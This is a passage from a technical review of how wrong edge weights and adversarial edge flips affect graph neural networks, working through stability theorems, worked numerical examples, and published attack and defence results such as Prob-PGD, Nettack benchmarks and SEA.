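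We can bound the two terms using the norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖, which measures how much the matrix can enlarge what it multiplies. For row normalisation, a convenient norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If no weight is negative, S and S + E both have a norm of 1, because the coefficients in each row are non-negative and add up to 1. Aggregation therefore can't enlarge the old error, and each layer adds a new error of at most ‖E‖‖H‖. The parameters can multiply both errors by at most ‖Θ‖, and ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers.

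After the first layer, the error is at most ‖E‖‖X‖‖Θ₁‖. The second layer passes on this amount and adds as much again, each multiplied by at most ‖Θ₂‖. After L layers, the error is at most

L × ‖E‖ × ‖Θ₁‖ × … × ‖Θ_L‖ × ‖X‖.

The same bound holds under symmetric normalisation if we measure S, E and the parameters by the greatest factor by which each can stretch a vector, and the features and outputs by the square root of the sum of their squared entries. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier bound of this form by Kenlay and others, with every factor squared.

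The derivation assumes that the layers have no biases, the constants that many networks add to each output. A bias cancels in Ĥ − H, but it can make H larger and so increase the new error in the next layer. The derivation also requires non-negative weights. If a's weight in the four-node example is −2.9, i's coefficients are 10, 10, 10 and −29, so the norm of S + E is 59 and each further layer could multiply the old error by up to that factor. Under symmetric normalisation, a weight that is wrong in only one of its two stored directions can also push the norm above 1, as it does in PyTorch Geometric.

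In the four-node example, E's row for i contains 0.15 for c and −0.05 for each of the others, a total of 0.3 in absolute value. Its row for c contains 1/6 and −1/6, so ‖E‖ is 1/3. With the parameters set to 1, the bound for one layer is 0.333, which is exactly the change at c. For two layers it is 0.667, more than four times the largest actual change. By seven layers it exceeds 2 and is useless, because averages of features between −1 and +1 cannot differ by more than 2.

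The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case at every step. It adds the old and new errors as if they always had the same sign, but at i the SE and E² terms partly offset the ES term. It leaves out how repeated averaging shrinks the differences between nodes and how ReLU removes some errors. It multiplies the maximum effects of all the parameter matrices, although the features that one matrix enlarges most may not be the ones that the next enlarges most. It must also hold for every possible set of features, including sets that the error would distort far more than it distorts the real ones.

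The bound applies to a trained network with fixed parameters. If the wrong weight is already in the training data, the parameters change too, and the bound doesn't cover that change.

### The stability theorems

*Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) gives the most detailed theory of how these networks respond to changed weights. Its theorems allow any real number as an edge weight, so they cover weight perturbations directly. Its layers are also more general than the GCN's. A layer can apply a graph filter, which combines several powers of the propagation matrix S, as in h₀X + h₁SX + h₂S²X, whose coefficients h₀, h₁ and h₂ are learned in training.

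The theorems describe a filter by its frequency response, h(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + ⋯. Any set of features is a sum of components, one for each eigenvector of S, and the filter multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by h(λ). Changing the edge weights changes the eigenvalues, and so the filter's response to each component. A small shift in λ can change the output considerably where h(λ) is steep, but has little effect where it is flat.

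Gama and colleagues measure the change in the graph in two ways. An absolute perturbation has the form S + E, as above. A relative perturbation has the form S + ES + SE, which makes the change on an edge depend on the weights around it, so weakly connected parts of the graph change less than strongly connected ones. They prefer the relative form because an absolute limit ignores the scale of the weights. Making the limit proportional to the norm of S wouldn't solve this, since large weights in one part of the graph would then allow large relative errors on small weights elsewhere. Both measures ignore differences that come only from numbering the nodes in another order.

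Each form has its own condition on the filter. A Lipschitz filter satisfies |h(λ₂) − h(λ₁)| ≤ C|λ₂ − λ₁| for some constant C, which limits its steepness everywhere. An integral Lipschitz filter satisfies

|h(λ₂) − h(λ₁)| ≤ C|λ₂ − λ₁| / (|λ₁ + λ₂|/2).

This filter can be very steep near zero but has to flatten out as λ grows. In both cases |h(λ)| must not exceed 1. If the norm of E is at most ε and the features have length 1, the output of a single filter changes by at most the following amounts, apart from terms of order ε².

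| Change to the graph | Filter | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Lipschitz | C(1 + m√N)ε |
| Relative | Integral Lipschitz | 2C(1 + m√N)ε |
| Relative, nearly uniform | Integral Lipschitz | 2Cε |

N is the number of nodes, and m measures how far the eigenvectors of E differ from those of S. If U and V are the matrices of those eigenvectors, m = (‖U − V‖ + 1)² − 1, which is never more than 8. For a network with L layers and F features in each hidden layer, the bound is L × F^(L−1) times as large. With 64 features, that factor is 128 for two layers and 12,288 for three. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro also wrote a shorter paper, *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019), on networks with one feature per layer, where the factor is L. They attribute the loss of stability in deeper networks to errors that grow as they pass from filter to filter.

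The standard GCN is a special case in which each filter is S multiplied by a parameter. According to the tutorial *Graph Neural Networks* (Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro, 2020), the stability results also hold for such networks, but the comparison of how well different filters separate features does not. The theorem's bound is very loose here, however. If the filter is S itself, its output changes by EX, which has size at most ‖E‖ for features of length 1. The theorem with C = 1 allows a change (1 + m√N) times as large. On a graph with 2,708 nodes, the size of Cora, that factor can be as high as 417. The bound is this loose for the GCN because the theorem covers filters with any number of powers of S.

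Gama and colleagues illustrate the two filter conditions with edge dilation, in which every entry of S grows by the same factor, 1 + ε. The eigenvectors stay the same and each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 + ε)λ. With a dilation of 5%, an eigenvalue of 0.1 moves to 0.105, but an eigenvalue of 100 moves to 105. A filter that responds only to eigenvalues between 99 and 101 would detect the second component before the change but not after it, even though the relative edge weights are unchanged. The output of a Lipschitz filter can change by about Cελ, which grows without limit as λ does. An integral Lipschitz filter changes by only about Cε, but it can't separate features with large eigenvalues. Gama and colleagues argue that the nonlinear step between layers overcomes this limitation, because a function such as ReLU moves part of the information to smaller eigenvalues, where a stable filter can separate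 it.

The standard GCN largely avoids this problem. The eigenvalues of its normalised matrix lie between −1 and 1, so it has no large eigenvalues to shift, and scaling all the raw weights by the same factor changes the result only because the self-loops stay fixed. The example matters more for networks that use raw weights.

The bound without √N does not apply to a single wrong weight. It requires E to be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that the weights must all grow or all shrink by nearly the same proportion, but one wrong weight changes only one edge.

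Gama and colleagues state that they are concerned with errors in estimating a graph and with graphs that change over time, "instead of crafted attacks". Their inequalities hold whatever the origin of the error, as long as it meets the conditions. But an attacker can search for the errors that come closest to the bound, and a limit on the change in the output does not by itself show that a prediction stays the same. (Guarantees for single predictions need other methods.)

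### Testing the theorems on movie ratings

This study includes an experiment on real edge weights, unlike most work on damaged graphs. Gama and colleagues used 100,000 movie ratings from 943 users. Each of the 1,582 nodes was a movie, and the weight between two movies was the correlation between their ratings. They kept each movie's ten nearest neighbours and trained networks to predict a user's rating of *Star Wars* from that user's other ratings. The networks had one layer of filters with 64 outputs, followed by a linear step. One network could learn any filter, while another had a training penalty that favoured integral Lipschitz filters. A third model had no ReLU.

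The first test changed only the edge weights, after training, and kept the same edges. Each node i was given a random number eᵢ between (1 − ε)ε and ε, and the weight between i and j was multiplied by 1 + eᵢ + eⱼ, for values of ε from 0.001 to 1. For small ε, the prediction error of all three models hardly changed. As ε grew, it changed least for the network with the penalty.

This supports the theory, but it is a mild test of what a wrong weight can do. At ε = 0.1, every weight rises by 18% to 20%, so their proportions barely change. The harm in the four-node example came from one weight growing while the others stayed the same.

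In the second, more realistic test, Gama and colleagues trained the models on a graph estimated from most of the ratings and ran them on graphs estimated from fewer ratings. The output of the network with the penalty changed roughly a tenth as much as that of the unrestricted network, which was slightly more stable than the model without ReLU. The theoretical bounds were well above the measured changes in both tests. Gama and colleagues attributed this to the eigenvector term, which has to cover every possible perturbation.

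### Average errors instead of the worst case

Wang and colleagues point out that signal processing researchers tend to report that these networks are stable, while computer scientists report that attackers can easily fool them. The two findings are compatible because a stability bound limits how much a small change in the graph can alter the output, but a very small change can still flip a prediction close to the boundary between two classes. Attackers also look for the most harmful change, while most errors in real data are not chosen to do harm.

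Wang and colleagues therefore study random errors, where every existing edge disappears with one probability and every missing edge appears with another. They show that the expected change in a network's output is at most a constant times the expected size of the error in the matrix, plus another constant. For a filter that uses the kth power of S, the bound is proportional to kλ^(k−1)‖E‖, where λ is the larger of the norms of the correct and corrupted matrices. This grows linearly with k when λ is 1, like the factor L in the worst-case bound, but exponentially when λ is greater than 1, as it usually is without normalisation.

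Wang and colleagues tested this on Cora with trained networks, deleting between 5% and 30% of the edges at random and repeating each setting 101 times. The output changed gradually in a simplified GCN that uses the normalised matrix and has no ReLU between its aggregation steps, the linear case worked out above. It changed much faster in GIN, which sums neighbours' features without normalising. They name several possible causes, including the norm of the matrix and the networks' different parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

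All their graphs are unweighted and all their errors are edge flips. The layer-by-layer part of the proof works for any E, including one that comes from wrong weights, but the formulas for the expected size of E don't cover wrong weights because they count added and deleted edges. For weight errors in an unnormalised matrix, the corresponding quantity would be the largest sum of absolute errors on any one node's edges, and its expected value would depend on the typical size of the errors.

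Zhang and colleagues average over the features instead of the graph errors. For a linear filter, let E be the change in the filter's matrix, and let K be a matrix that records, for each pair of nodes, the average product of their features. The expected squared change in the output is then exactly the trace of EKEᵀ, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. This formula allows weighted graphs, so we can apply it to i's first-layer error. The entries in i's row of E are 0.15 for c and −0.05 for a, b and i itself. Suppose all features are either +1 or −1, with each value equally likely. The typical error at i, measured as the square root of the expected square, depends on how the features vary together:

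- If all four nodes always share the same feature, the error is 0.
- If their features are independent, the error is 0.173.
- If c always has the opposite feature to the other three, the error is 0.3.

The same error in an edge weight can have different effects, depending on how similar the connected nodes are. A worst-case bound covers only the case where they are very different, but most edges in a homophilous graph connect fairly similar nodes.

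The formula also shows when errors reinforce each other. For a filter that uses the raw adjacency matrix, Zhang and colleagues find that edge flips tend to do most harm when they share a node. For instance, adding two edges to one node has a greater expected effect if the new neighbours have positively correlated features. With weight errors, the signed size of each error replaces the +1 for an added edge or the −1 for a deleted one, so the effect of a single error grows with the square of its size.

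For networks with several layers and ReLU, Zhang and colleagues can give only an upper bound on the error. The bound includes the same expected change and a second term, which depends on the norm of E and the overall size of the features, but not on how the features vary together. This second term matters more with every layer.

### The Prob-PGD test

Zhang and colleagues turned their formula into an attack called Prob-PGD, which looks for the edge flips with the largest expected effect. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method represents the choice to flip each edge as a continuous number and improves these numbers step by step. It doesn't need the labels. They compared it with random flips and an older method that searches in the same way but for the worst-case change.

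They attacked trained networks without retraining them. MUTAG is a set of 188 molecules and ENZYMES is a set of 600 proteins. Each molecule or protein is a graph that the network classifies as a whole. The attacks on these two sets changed 5% of the edges. On Cora, they flipped 1,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the number in the graph. The table shows average accuracy over ten trained networks.

| Network and dataset | No attack (%) | Random flips (%) | Worst-case method (%) | Prob-PGD (%) |
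|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, MUTAG | 70.00 | 73.16 | 69.21 | 42.89 |
| GCN, ENZYMES | 56.33 | 49.58 | 52.58 | 44.25 |
| GCN, Cora | 80.06 | 78.30 | 78.47 | 77.88 |
| GIN, Cora | 74.92 | 71.75 | 73.76 | 56.67 |

The worst-case method did less damage than random flips in three of these four rows, which suggests that the features it is designed for seldom occur in the data. Prob-PGD did the most damage in all four, and in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset that Zhang and colleagues tested. But on Cora, the GCN lost only 2.2 points under Prob-PGD, less than half a point more than under random flips, while GIN, which has no normalisation, lost 18. The large drop on MUTAG was measured on a test set of about 38 molecules.

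Zhang and colleagues also followed the error through five layers of a GCN. They used artificial graphs with 100 nodes, flipped 20 edges and repeated the test 200 times with random parameters. Prob-PGD caused the largest change in every layer, but its lead over the other methods shrank in deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their bound becomes looser with depth and that oversmoothing may contribute. Similarly, in the four-node example, all nodes have nearly the same value after many layers, so it matters less where the error began.

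Prob-PGD only adds and deletes edges. The formula behind it would work equally well with edge weights, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Scoring the noise on a single edge

In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead score each possible edge individually. They define the noise of an added edge as the coefficient that symmetric normalisation would give the edge in the target's sum, multiplied by the dissimilarity between the edge's two endpoints. They calculate dissimilarity from the class probabilities that the network assigns to the two nodes.

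This closely resembles the single-layer formula, with dissimilarity in place of the gap, and leads to similar conclusions. Fang and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, targets with few neighbours are easier to attack, and that a new neighbour does more harm if it has few neighbours of its own or differs more from the target.

Fang and colleagues' proofs cover a one-layer GCN on a homophilous graph, with features that directly indicate each node's class. Further layers affect the score only through the class probabilities, which the full network computes. The score therefore estimates the harm to the target at one end of the edge, and it wouldn't include the loss at a node like a, which has no corrupted edge of its own. They also consider only added edges. To score a wrong weight on an existing edge, one would have to use the change in the edge's coefficient, since the edge already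 contributed to the sum before the error.

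## How does changing a weight differ from adding or deleting an edge?

Most published measurements concern edge flips, while the algebra in the last two sections concerned weights. The two kinds of change overlap. Lowering the weight of an edge to zero takes the neighbour out of the average, just as deleting the edge does. In the four-node example, i's average falls from 0.5 to 0.333 whether a's edge disappears or stays in the data with a weight of 0. Deletion is therefore the limit of lowering a weight. (As before, results without a named source are algebra.)

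Setting an edge's weight to 0 has the same effect as deleting the edge under both normalisations in their standard weighted form. The results differ in software that divides by the number of neighbours instead of the weighted degree, as DGL's graph convolution does by default. Such software still counts a node joined by a zero-weight edge as a neighbour, so i's value would be 0.25, compared with 0.333 if the edge were deleted.

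Raising an edge's weight by 1 resembles adding an edge. If we leave c's weight at 1 and connect i to another node, e, which also has the feature −1, i's average becomes (1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 5 = 0.2. Doubling c's weight gives the same average, because an extra unit of weight affects i just as a second copy of c would. A weight of 100 has the same effect as a hundred copies.

The two changes match exactly only at i, in one layer and with row normalisation. Doubling c's weight also pulls c towards i, whereas the new edge pulls e towards i and does not change c. If e has no other neighbours, i's value after a second layer is therefore 0.573 with the doubling but 0.44 with the insertion. Under symmetric normalisation, the two changes differ even in the first layer. Doubling c's weight gives i a sum of 0.316, while inserting the edge to e gives 0.2 if e's weighted degree after the insertion is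 2, and 0.416 if it is 20.

### What reweighting cannot do

Inserting an edge can bring a new feature into a node's neighbourhood, whereas changing a weight to another positive value can only change the proportions of the features already there.

With row normalisation, reweighting edges cannot push i's average outside the range of its own feature and its neighbours' features. For example, suppose i's only neighbours are a and b, so that every feature in its average is +1. Any positive weights on the two edges leave the average at 1. Adding an edge to a node with feature −1 lowers the average to (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, and adding three more such edges makes it negative.

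The limit carries over to classification if the network has no ReLU. The parameters then turn each node's features into a score for each class, and the margin is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score. The margin at i is a weighted sum of the margins that i and its neighbours would have on their own. If all of those are positive, i's margin is positive whatever the weights, because no coefficient is negative. With two layers, the same holds if the margins of all nodes within two hops are positive.

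Symmetric normalisation preserves the sign of the margin but not its size. Suppose i has one neighbour, a hub with a weighted degree of 100, and both have the feature +1. The sum at i is 0.571. Raising the weight of their edge from 1 to 10 lowers the sum to 0.380. This is still positive, so the prediction stays the same if the cut-off is zero, but it changes if a bias in the final layer shifts the cut-off to 0.5. Row normalisation doesn't have this problem, since its coefficients always add up to 1.

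The argument also fails with ReLU, but in a different way. Suppose that nodes with a value v near +1 or −1 belong to one class and nodes with v near 0 belong to another. Every node also has a second feature, which is always 1. The first layer of a two-layer network can compute ReLU(v), ReLU(−v) and the constant 1. The second layer can then combine them into the score ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) − 1/2, which is positive when v is near +1 or −1 and negative when v is near 0.

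A node with feature +1 and a node with feature −1 would each score 0.5 on their own, so the network would put both in the correct class. If an edge with a weight of 0.1 connects them, their row-normalised averages are 0.818 and −0.818, and both score 0.318. With a weight of 1, both averages are 0 and both scores are −0.5. The averages stay within the range of the original features, but the network assigns the middle of that range to another class. Reweighting has no effect on a row-normalised two-layer network with ReLU only if all the features within two hops are identical.

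### Which nodes are exposed

Reweighting can therefore harm nodes whose neighbours belong to more than one class. In a homophilous graph, these are mostly nodes near the border between two classes. Adding an edge can also harm a node whose neighbours all share its class.

A neighbourhood can be mixed even when all its papers share a class, because the network aggregates their features. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's network without aggregation reached only 55.1% accuracy, so many papers have words that point to the wrong class. Raising the weight on an edge to such a paper could do harm.

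Attacks that can flip edges use the freedom that reweighting lacks. On Citeseer, the attack presented in *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023) tended to connect nodes with dissimilar features and different labels, and to remove edges between similar nodes with the same label. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that linking a target to a node of its own class can instead make the graph more robust. This is consistent with the formula, in which a third neighbour with +1 would raise i's average from 0.5 to 0.6, just as doubling a's weight would.

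Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation*, point out that attackers and developers use the same operations for opposite purposes. Some training methods remove edges to improve accuracy, and attacks remove edges to reduce it. The outcome depends on which edges each method or attack chooses. All eleven graph attacks that Liu and colleagues list add or remove edges.

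### Three ways to measure a budget

To compare reweighting with edge flips, we need a common measure of how much an attacker changes the graph. An attacker's budget can limit the number of edges changed, the total size of the changes, or the change in each weight relative to its original value. The next table lists four ways to bring i's average from 0.5 to exactly 0 in one row-normalised layer.

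| Change | Edges changed | Total change | Largest relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise c's weight from 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Delete the edges to a and b | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Insert edges to two nodes with −1 | 2 | 2 | undefined |
| Lower a and b to 0.33 and raise c to 1.67 | 3 | 2 | 67% |

Counting changed edges makes the first change look smallest, but only because the count ignores how much a weight changes. If a weight can grow without limit, changing one edge is enough to flip any node that has a neighbour on the other side of the cut-off. Even the node with 40 connections from the earlier example flips when the weight of one edge rises from 1 to 21. A budget of one edge would therefore not distinguish fragile nodes from robust ones.

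With a cut-off t, i's class depends on the sign of the sum of w × (x − t) over i and its neighbours. In the example this sum is 2, and each unit of added or removed weight changes it by 1 because every feature is one unit from the cut-off. Bringing the sum to zero therefore takes a total change of 2 in every row. A limit on total weight change constrains the three operations equally when all features are equally far from the cut-off.

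When features vary, insertion has an advantage because the attacker can choose a new neighbor from the whole graph. With a cut-off of 0.5, the sum for Ana in the message network is 15 × 0.3 − 9 × 0.4 = 0.9. Each extra message with Carla lowers it by 0.4, so three are enough to put Ana in sales. Only two would be needed with a new contact who never sends code, since each would lower the sum by 0.5.

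A relative budget suits errors that grow with the weight, such as a sensor that reads 10% too high. It rules out insertion, because any percentage of zero is zero, and deletion, as long as the limit is below 100%. But it can still allow a lot of harm if the attacker may change every edge. If every weight may vary by 10%, the worst case leaves Ana's average at 0.504, barely enough to keep her classified as engineering. A limit of 11.2% would let the attacker move her to sales by lowering Ben's weight and raising Carla's.

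Studies of edge flips can count the changed edges, because every flip in a binary graph has the same size. Zhang and colleagues, for example, let their attacker add or delete up to m edges. Liu and colleagues describe budgets as the ratio of changed edges to all edges, which most attacks keep low so that the changes are hard to notice. For new nodes with weighted edges, Kohli and Sikdar limit the norm of the added weights instead.

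*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a fixed budget of flips is too small for some nodes and needlessly large for others. Its attack, MiBTack, searches for the smallest number of flips that changes each node's predicted class. It looks for the most harmful flips within the current budget, then reduces the budget if they succeed and increases it if they fail. The paper uses the resulting number to measure each node's robustness. For one weight, the formula from the single-layer case, δ = d(h − t) / (t − xⱼ), gives the corresponding measure directly, but a network with several layers and ReLU would need a search.

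An attacker who can change weights by any amount may still end up adding and deleting edges. *Coupled-Space Attacks against Random-Walk-based Anomaly Detection* (2023) attacks a weighted graph, although the target is a method that finds outliers by random walks, not a GCN. With a small budget, the attack mostly deleted edges with weights close to 1 and added edges where the weight had been close to 0, so it changed a few weights by nearly the maximum amount instead of changing many slightly.

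### Fractional values in flip attacks

Some flip attacks use fractional values during their search, which makes them look like attacks on weights. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used one based on projected gradient descent (PGD).

They give every pair of nodes a variable s, which is 1 if the attack flips the pair's edge and 0 if it does not. As in Prob-PGD, the search lets s take any value between 0 and 1, because a variable that can only be 0 or 1 has no gradient to follow. The attack then works as follows:

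1. It calculates how a small change in each s would affect the network's predictions, and moves all the values in the most harmful direction.
2. It limits each value to the range from 0 to 1. If the values add up to more than the budget, it subtracts the same amount from all of them before applying the limits, so that the sum equals the budget.
3. After many rounds, it treats each s as the probability of a flip and draws several sets of flips at random. It keeps the most harmful set that stays within the budget.

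During the search, the network does receive fractional weights. If s is 0.3 for the existing edge between i and a, the network uses a weight of 0.7 for that edge, and i's average is 0.459. But the final graph contains only zeros and ones. The edge is removed with a probability of 30%, which leaves i at 0.333, and otherwise it stays and i remains at 0.5. The expected average is 0.45, so the fractional graph does not match even the mean of the possible outcomes.

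The same interpretation applies to related attacks. PR-BCD saves time by updating only a sample of the node pairs in each round, and the survey of trustworthy networks describes its values as probabilities of flipping an edge. Meta-PGD applies the method to poisoning. It traces the effect of each change through the network's training, then samples a binary graph. The published results for these attacks therefore measure the effects of edge flips.

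Stopping before the final draw would produce a weighted graph, but it would be a limited test of reweighting. If every existing weight is 1, values of s between 0 and 1 can lower existing weights or insert weak edges, but they cannot raise a weight above 1. An attack on weights alone would have to keep s at 0 for all missing edges and allow existing weights a wider range.

### How much damage a few flips do

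Flip attacks show how sensitive trained networks are to small changes in the graph. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) retested six published attacks and their own simple baseline under the same conditions, using more than 453,000 training runs across six datasets. All the graphs have binary adjacency matrices.

Each attack targeted one node's prediction, with a budget of one to five flips. The attacks were grey-box, so the attacker planned the flips on a substitute model. In each run, Ngo and colleagues chose 50 correctly classified targets: ten with the highest degrees, ten with the lowest degrees, ten with the largest margins, ten with the smallest margins and ten at random. They used five random splits of each of the smaller datasets, with three runs per split. They tuned each network on clean data first.

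The next table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after evasion attacks. Nettack is an older attack that selects the most harmful flips one by one. The baseline adds edges to well-connected nodes or removes edges to neighbours with large feature values. It makes some choices at random and uses no substitute model.

| Dataset | Best attack, 1 flip | Nettack, 1 flip | Nettack, 5 flips | Baseline, 1 flip | Baseline, 5 flips |
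|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.13 | 29.60 | 63.73 | 13.20 | 32.13 |
| Citeseer | 34.53 | 28.13 | 59.73 | 15.20 | 42.13 |
| Pubmed | 35.87 | 33.73 | 58.67 | 10.93 | 23.60 |

A single flip near the right node was thus enough to change the prediction for about a third of the targets. Ngo and colleagues attacked each target separately and counted only the targets, so their percentages describe the risk to a node that someone has singled out. This is compatible with the smaller effect of Zhang and colleagues' Prob-PGD, which lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by only 2.2 points with 1,000 flips, because Prob-PGD spreads one set of flips over the whole graph and doesn't use the labels.

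Retraining on the altered graph made the attacks somewhat stronger. Across the three citation graphs and four undefended networks, Nettack's average success with one flip rose from 27.76% without retraining (evasion) to 32.48% with it (poisoning).

Attacks succeeded much less often against nodes with many neighbours. On Cora, the three strongest attacks succeeded against 88% of targets with one neighbour, 61% of those with five and 6% of those with fourteen, averaged over the four networks. The decline was uneven, with a success rate of 47% at twelve neighbours, and results varied widely between runs. The single-layer formula predicts the general trend. If the target has a self-loop, an inserted neighbour moves the average a third of the way towards the inserted neighbour's feature when the target has one existing neighbour, but only a sixteenth of the way when it has fourteen. Ngo and colleagues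 argue that earlier studies exaggerated the power of attacks by testing too few high-degree nodes.

Of the defences tested, GNNGuard was the most effective on the citation graphs. It reduces or removes the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes. With GNNGuard, attacks with one flip succeeded against only 6% to 8% of the targets on Cora. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, GNNGuard removed every edge. The attacks then had no effect, but the network could no longer use the graph.

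The pattern was different on Chameleon and a similar graph, Squirrel. Averaged over all attacks and undefended networks, one flip changed 33.96% of predictions on these two graphs and 27.78% on the citation graphs. Five flips changed 46.86% on these two graphs and 52.21% on the citation graphs. Mixed neighbourhoods are common in graphs like Chameleon and Squirrel, so reweighting should be able to affect more nodes there than on Cora, but the benchmark does not test this.

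The benchmark's figures cannot be used to estimate the effect of weight errors. One flip can connect a target to any node in the graph, whereas a weight change of the same size can only strengthen or weaken its connection to an existing neighbour. But if a weight can grow without limit, a single weight change could do more damage at a mixed node than one flip.

### Are weight changes harder to notice?

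Changing a weight leaves the list of edges intact, so comparing two edge lists or counting each node's neighbours would not reveal the change. This is the main reason to think attacks on weights are stealthier than adding or deleting edges. It applies only to graphs with real weights, since an unusual weight in a binary graph is easy to find.

In *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already made a similar argument about adding and deleting edges. They proposed removing one of a node's edges and connecting the node to a neighbour of a neighbour instead, which preserves the graph's number of edges and total degree. They also argued that this rewiring tends to change the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian less than adding an edge between distant nodes does.

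An attacker can do the same with weights. If someone moves two messages in the log from Ana's edge with Ben to her edge with Carla, the weights become 13 and 11. Ana's weighted degree stays at 25 and the total number of messages stays the same, but her average falls from 0.536 to 0.48, which puts her in sales. Only Ben's and Carla's totals change, by two messages each.

The eigenvalue argument gives less support to the claim. Ma and colleagues use a standard approximation for small changes, in which changing one edge weight by δ shifts an eigenvalue by δ(uᵢ − uⱼ)², where uᵢ and uⱼ are the entries of the corresponding eigenvector at the two ends of the edge. Raising a weight from 1 to 2 therefore shifts each eigenvalue as far as deleting the edge would, but in the opposite direction. Raising the weight to 3 shifts each eigenvalue twice as far. By this measure, a weight change is less noticeable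 than a flip only if it changes the weight by a smaller amount.

Statistics for the whole graph are weak evidence that an attack is imperceptible. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* cites the similar degree distributions before and after its attack as such evidence. But the distribution could stay almost the same even if one node gained a very strange neighbour, which someone who looked at that node might notice at once.

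The claim also depends on who could change a weight but not an edge. Carla can inflate the weight of her edge with Ana by sending more messages, but she could just as easily write to Ben and create a new edge. In networks built from people's behaviour, anyone who can strengthen a connection can often start one too. *EDoG* (2022), which presents a detector of malicious edges, describes adding edges as usually easier and more practical than deleting them.

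An attacker who can change only the weights is more plausible when the edges are set separately. In a traffic network, the edges may follow a public road map while the weights come from measured travel times. An attacker who tampered with the measurements could change the weights but could not add a road. The same applies to a database that protects its list of edges but updates the weights automatically. In other graphs, the weights determine the edges, so changing a weight can also add or delete an edge. Gama and colleagues' movie graph kept only each movie's ten nearest neighbours, so false ratings could change the correlations enough to replace one neighbour with another.

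Experiments are needed to show whether a detector would miss a changed weight, and tests of adding or deleting edges are not enough. *EDoG* deals mainly with added edges and describes structural attacks only as adding and deleting edges. Kohli and Sikdar's results don't settle the question either, because they assume that the network uses the matrix without filtering it first.

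## How do attackers choose which weights to change, and how much damage follows?

Most edges in a large graph have little influence on any one prediction, so an attacker who can make only limited changes has to find the few that matter. The common method is to rank edges by how strongly the network's output responds to their weights, then change the weights of the highest-ranked edges. Three recent preprints do this in different ways. SEA and IGA-LWP change the weights of existing edges, while PEANUT adds new nodes and chooses the weights of the edges that connect them to the graph.

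### Ranking edges by their effect

For a single row-normalised layer, the ranking follows from the formula for one wrong weight. If the weight between i and j changes by a very small amount, i's average changes at a rate of

(xⱼ − h) / d

per unit of weight. This rate is the gradient of i's average with respect to the weight. In the four-node example, i has an average of 0.5 and a weighted degree of 4, so the gradient is −0.375 for c's edge and 0.125 for a's and b's. To lower i's average, an attacker can raise c's weight or lower a's or b's. The change to c's edge is three times as effective.

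The gradient is exact only for very small changes. It predicts that raising c's weight by 1 will lower i's average by 0.375, but the average actually falls by 0.3. It predicts that lowering a's weight to zero will reduce the average by 0.125, but the actual drop is 0.167. The gradient still ranks the edges correctly here, but it can rank them wrongly when changes are large, so an attacker does better to recalculate the gradients after each step.

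With more layers, the most influential edge may not be connected to the target. Suppose the attacker wants to lower a's value after two layers. The gradient of that value is −0.0625 for the weight of a's only edge, which connects it to i, and −0.1875 for the weight of the edge between i and c. An attacker who can change any weight should therefore raise the one between i and c rather than a's own. An attacker who can change only a's edge gets a third of the effect from the same small increase.

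### SEA: a score from two graphs

Wang's attack ranks edges without using gradients. It compares the input graph with a nearest-neighbour graph on the same nodes. To build the nearest-neighbour graph, the attacker connects each node to the nodes with the most similar representations in a hidden layer of the trained network.

An edge is suspicious if it joins two nodes in the input graph whose representations are far apart. To find such edges, the method looks for a way of assigning a number to every node, written as a vector v, that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

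ζ = vᵀL_X v / vᵀL_Y v.

L_X and L_Y are the Laplacians of the input graph and the nearest-neighbour graph. In its basic form, vᵀLv is the sum of the squared differences in v across a graph's edges. If v is 1 for one group of nodes and 0 for all others, vᵀLv counts the edges that leave the group. If 12 edges leave it in the input graph and 3 in the nearest-neighbour graph, the ratio ζ is 4. A high ratio therefore marks a boundary that many input edges cross, even though the network's representations on the two sides are mostly different.

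The vectors with the highest ratios are the leading eigenvectors of L_Y⁺L_X, where L_Y⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L_Y (a substitute for the inverse, which a Laplacian does not have). The score of the edge between p and q adds up the squared differences between its endpoints over the first s of these vectors:

score(p, q) = Σₖ ζₖ (vₖ(p) − vₖ(q))².

This score has a similar role to the gap xⱼ − h in the single-layer formula. Computing it requires no labels, but it does require the hidden representations, so the attacker must have access to the model's internals. The score has no separate term for the weighted degree, so it does not directly account for the fact that, when two nodes are equally far from a neighbour, the one with fewer edges is easier to move.

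Wang used the scores to choose 10% of Cora's edges and raised their weights from 1 to 2. Wang then compared the effect with that of the random changes described earlier, which had raised the GCN's accuracy slightly. The test also included GAT, a network that learns how much attention to give each neighbour.

| Network | Accuracy lost, edges chosen by score (points) | Accuracy lost, random edges (points) |
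|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.23 | −0.25 |
| GAT | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.62 | 0.23 |

The chosen edges did more harm than random ones in all three networks, although both attacks changed the same number of edges by the same amount. But the losses are small, since 1.23 points on Cora's usual test set of 1,000 papers is about 12 papers.

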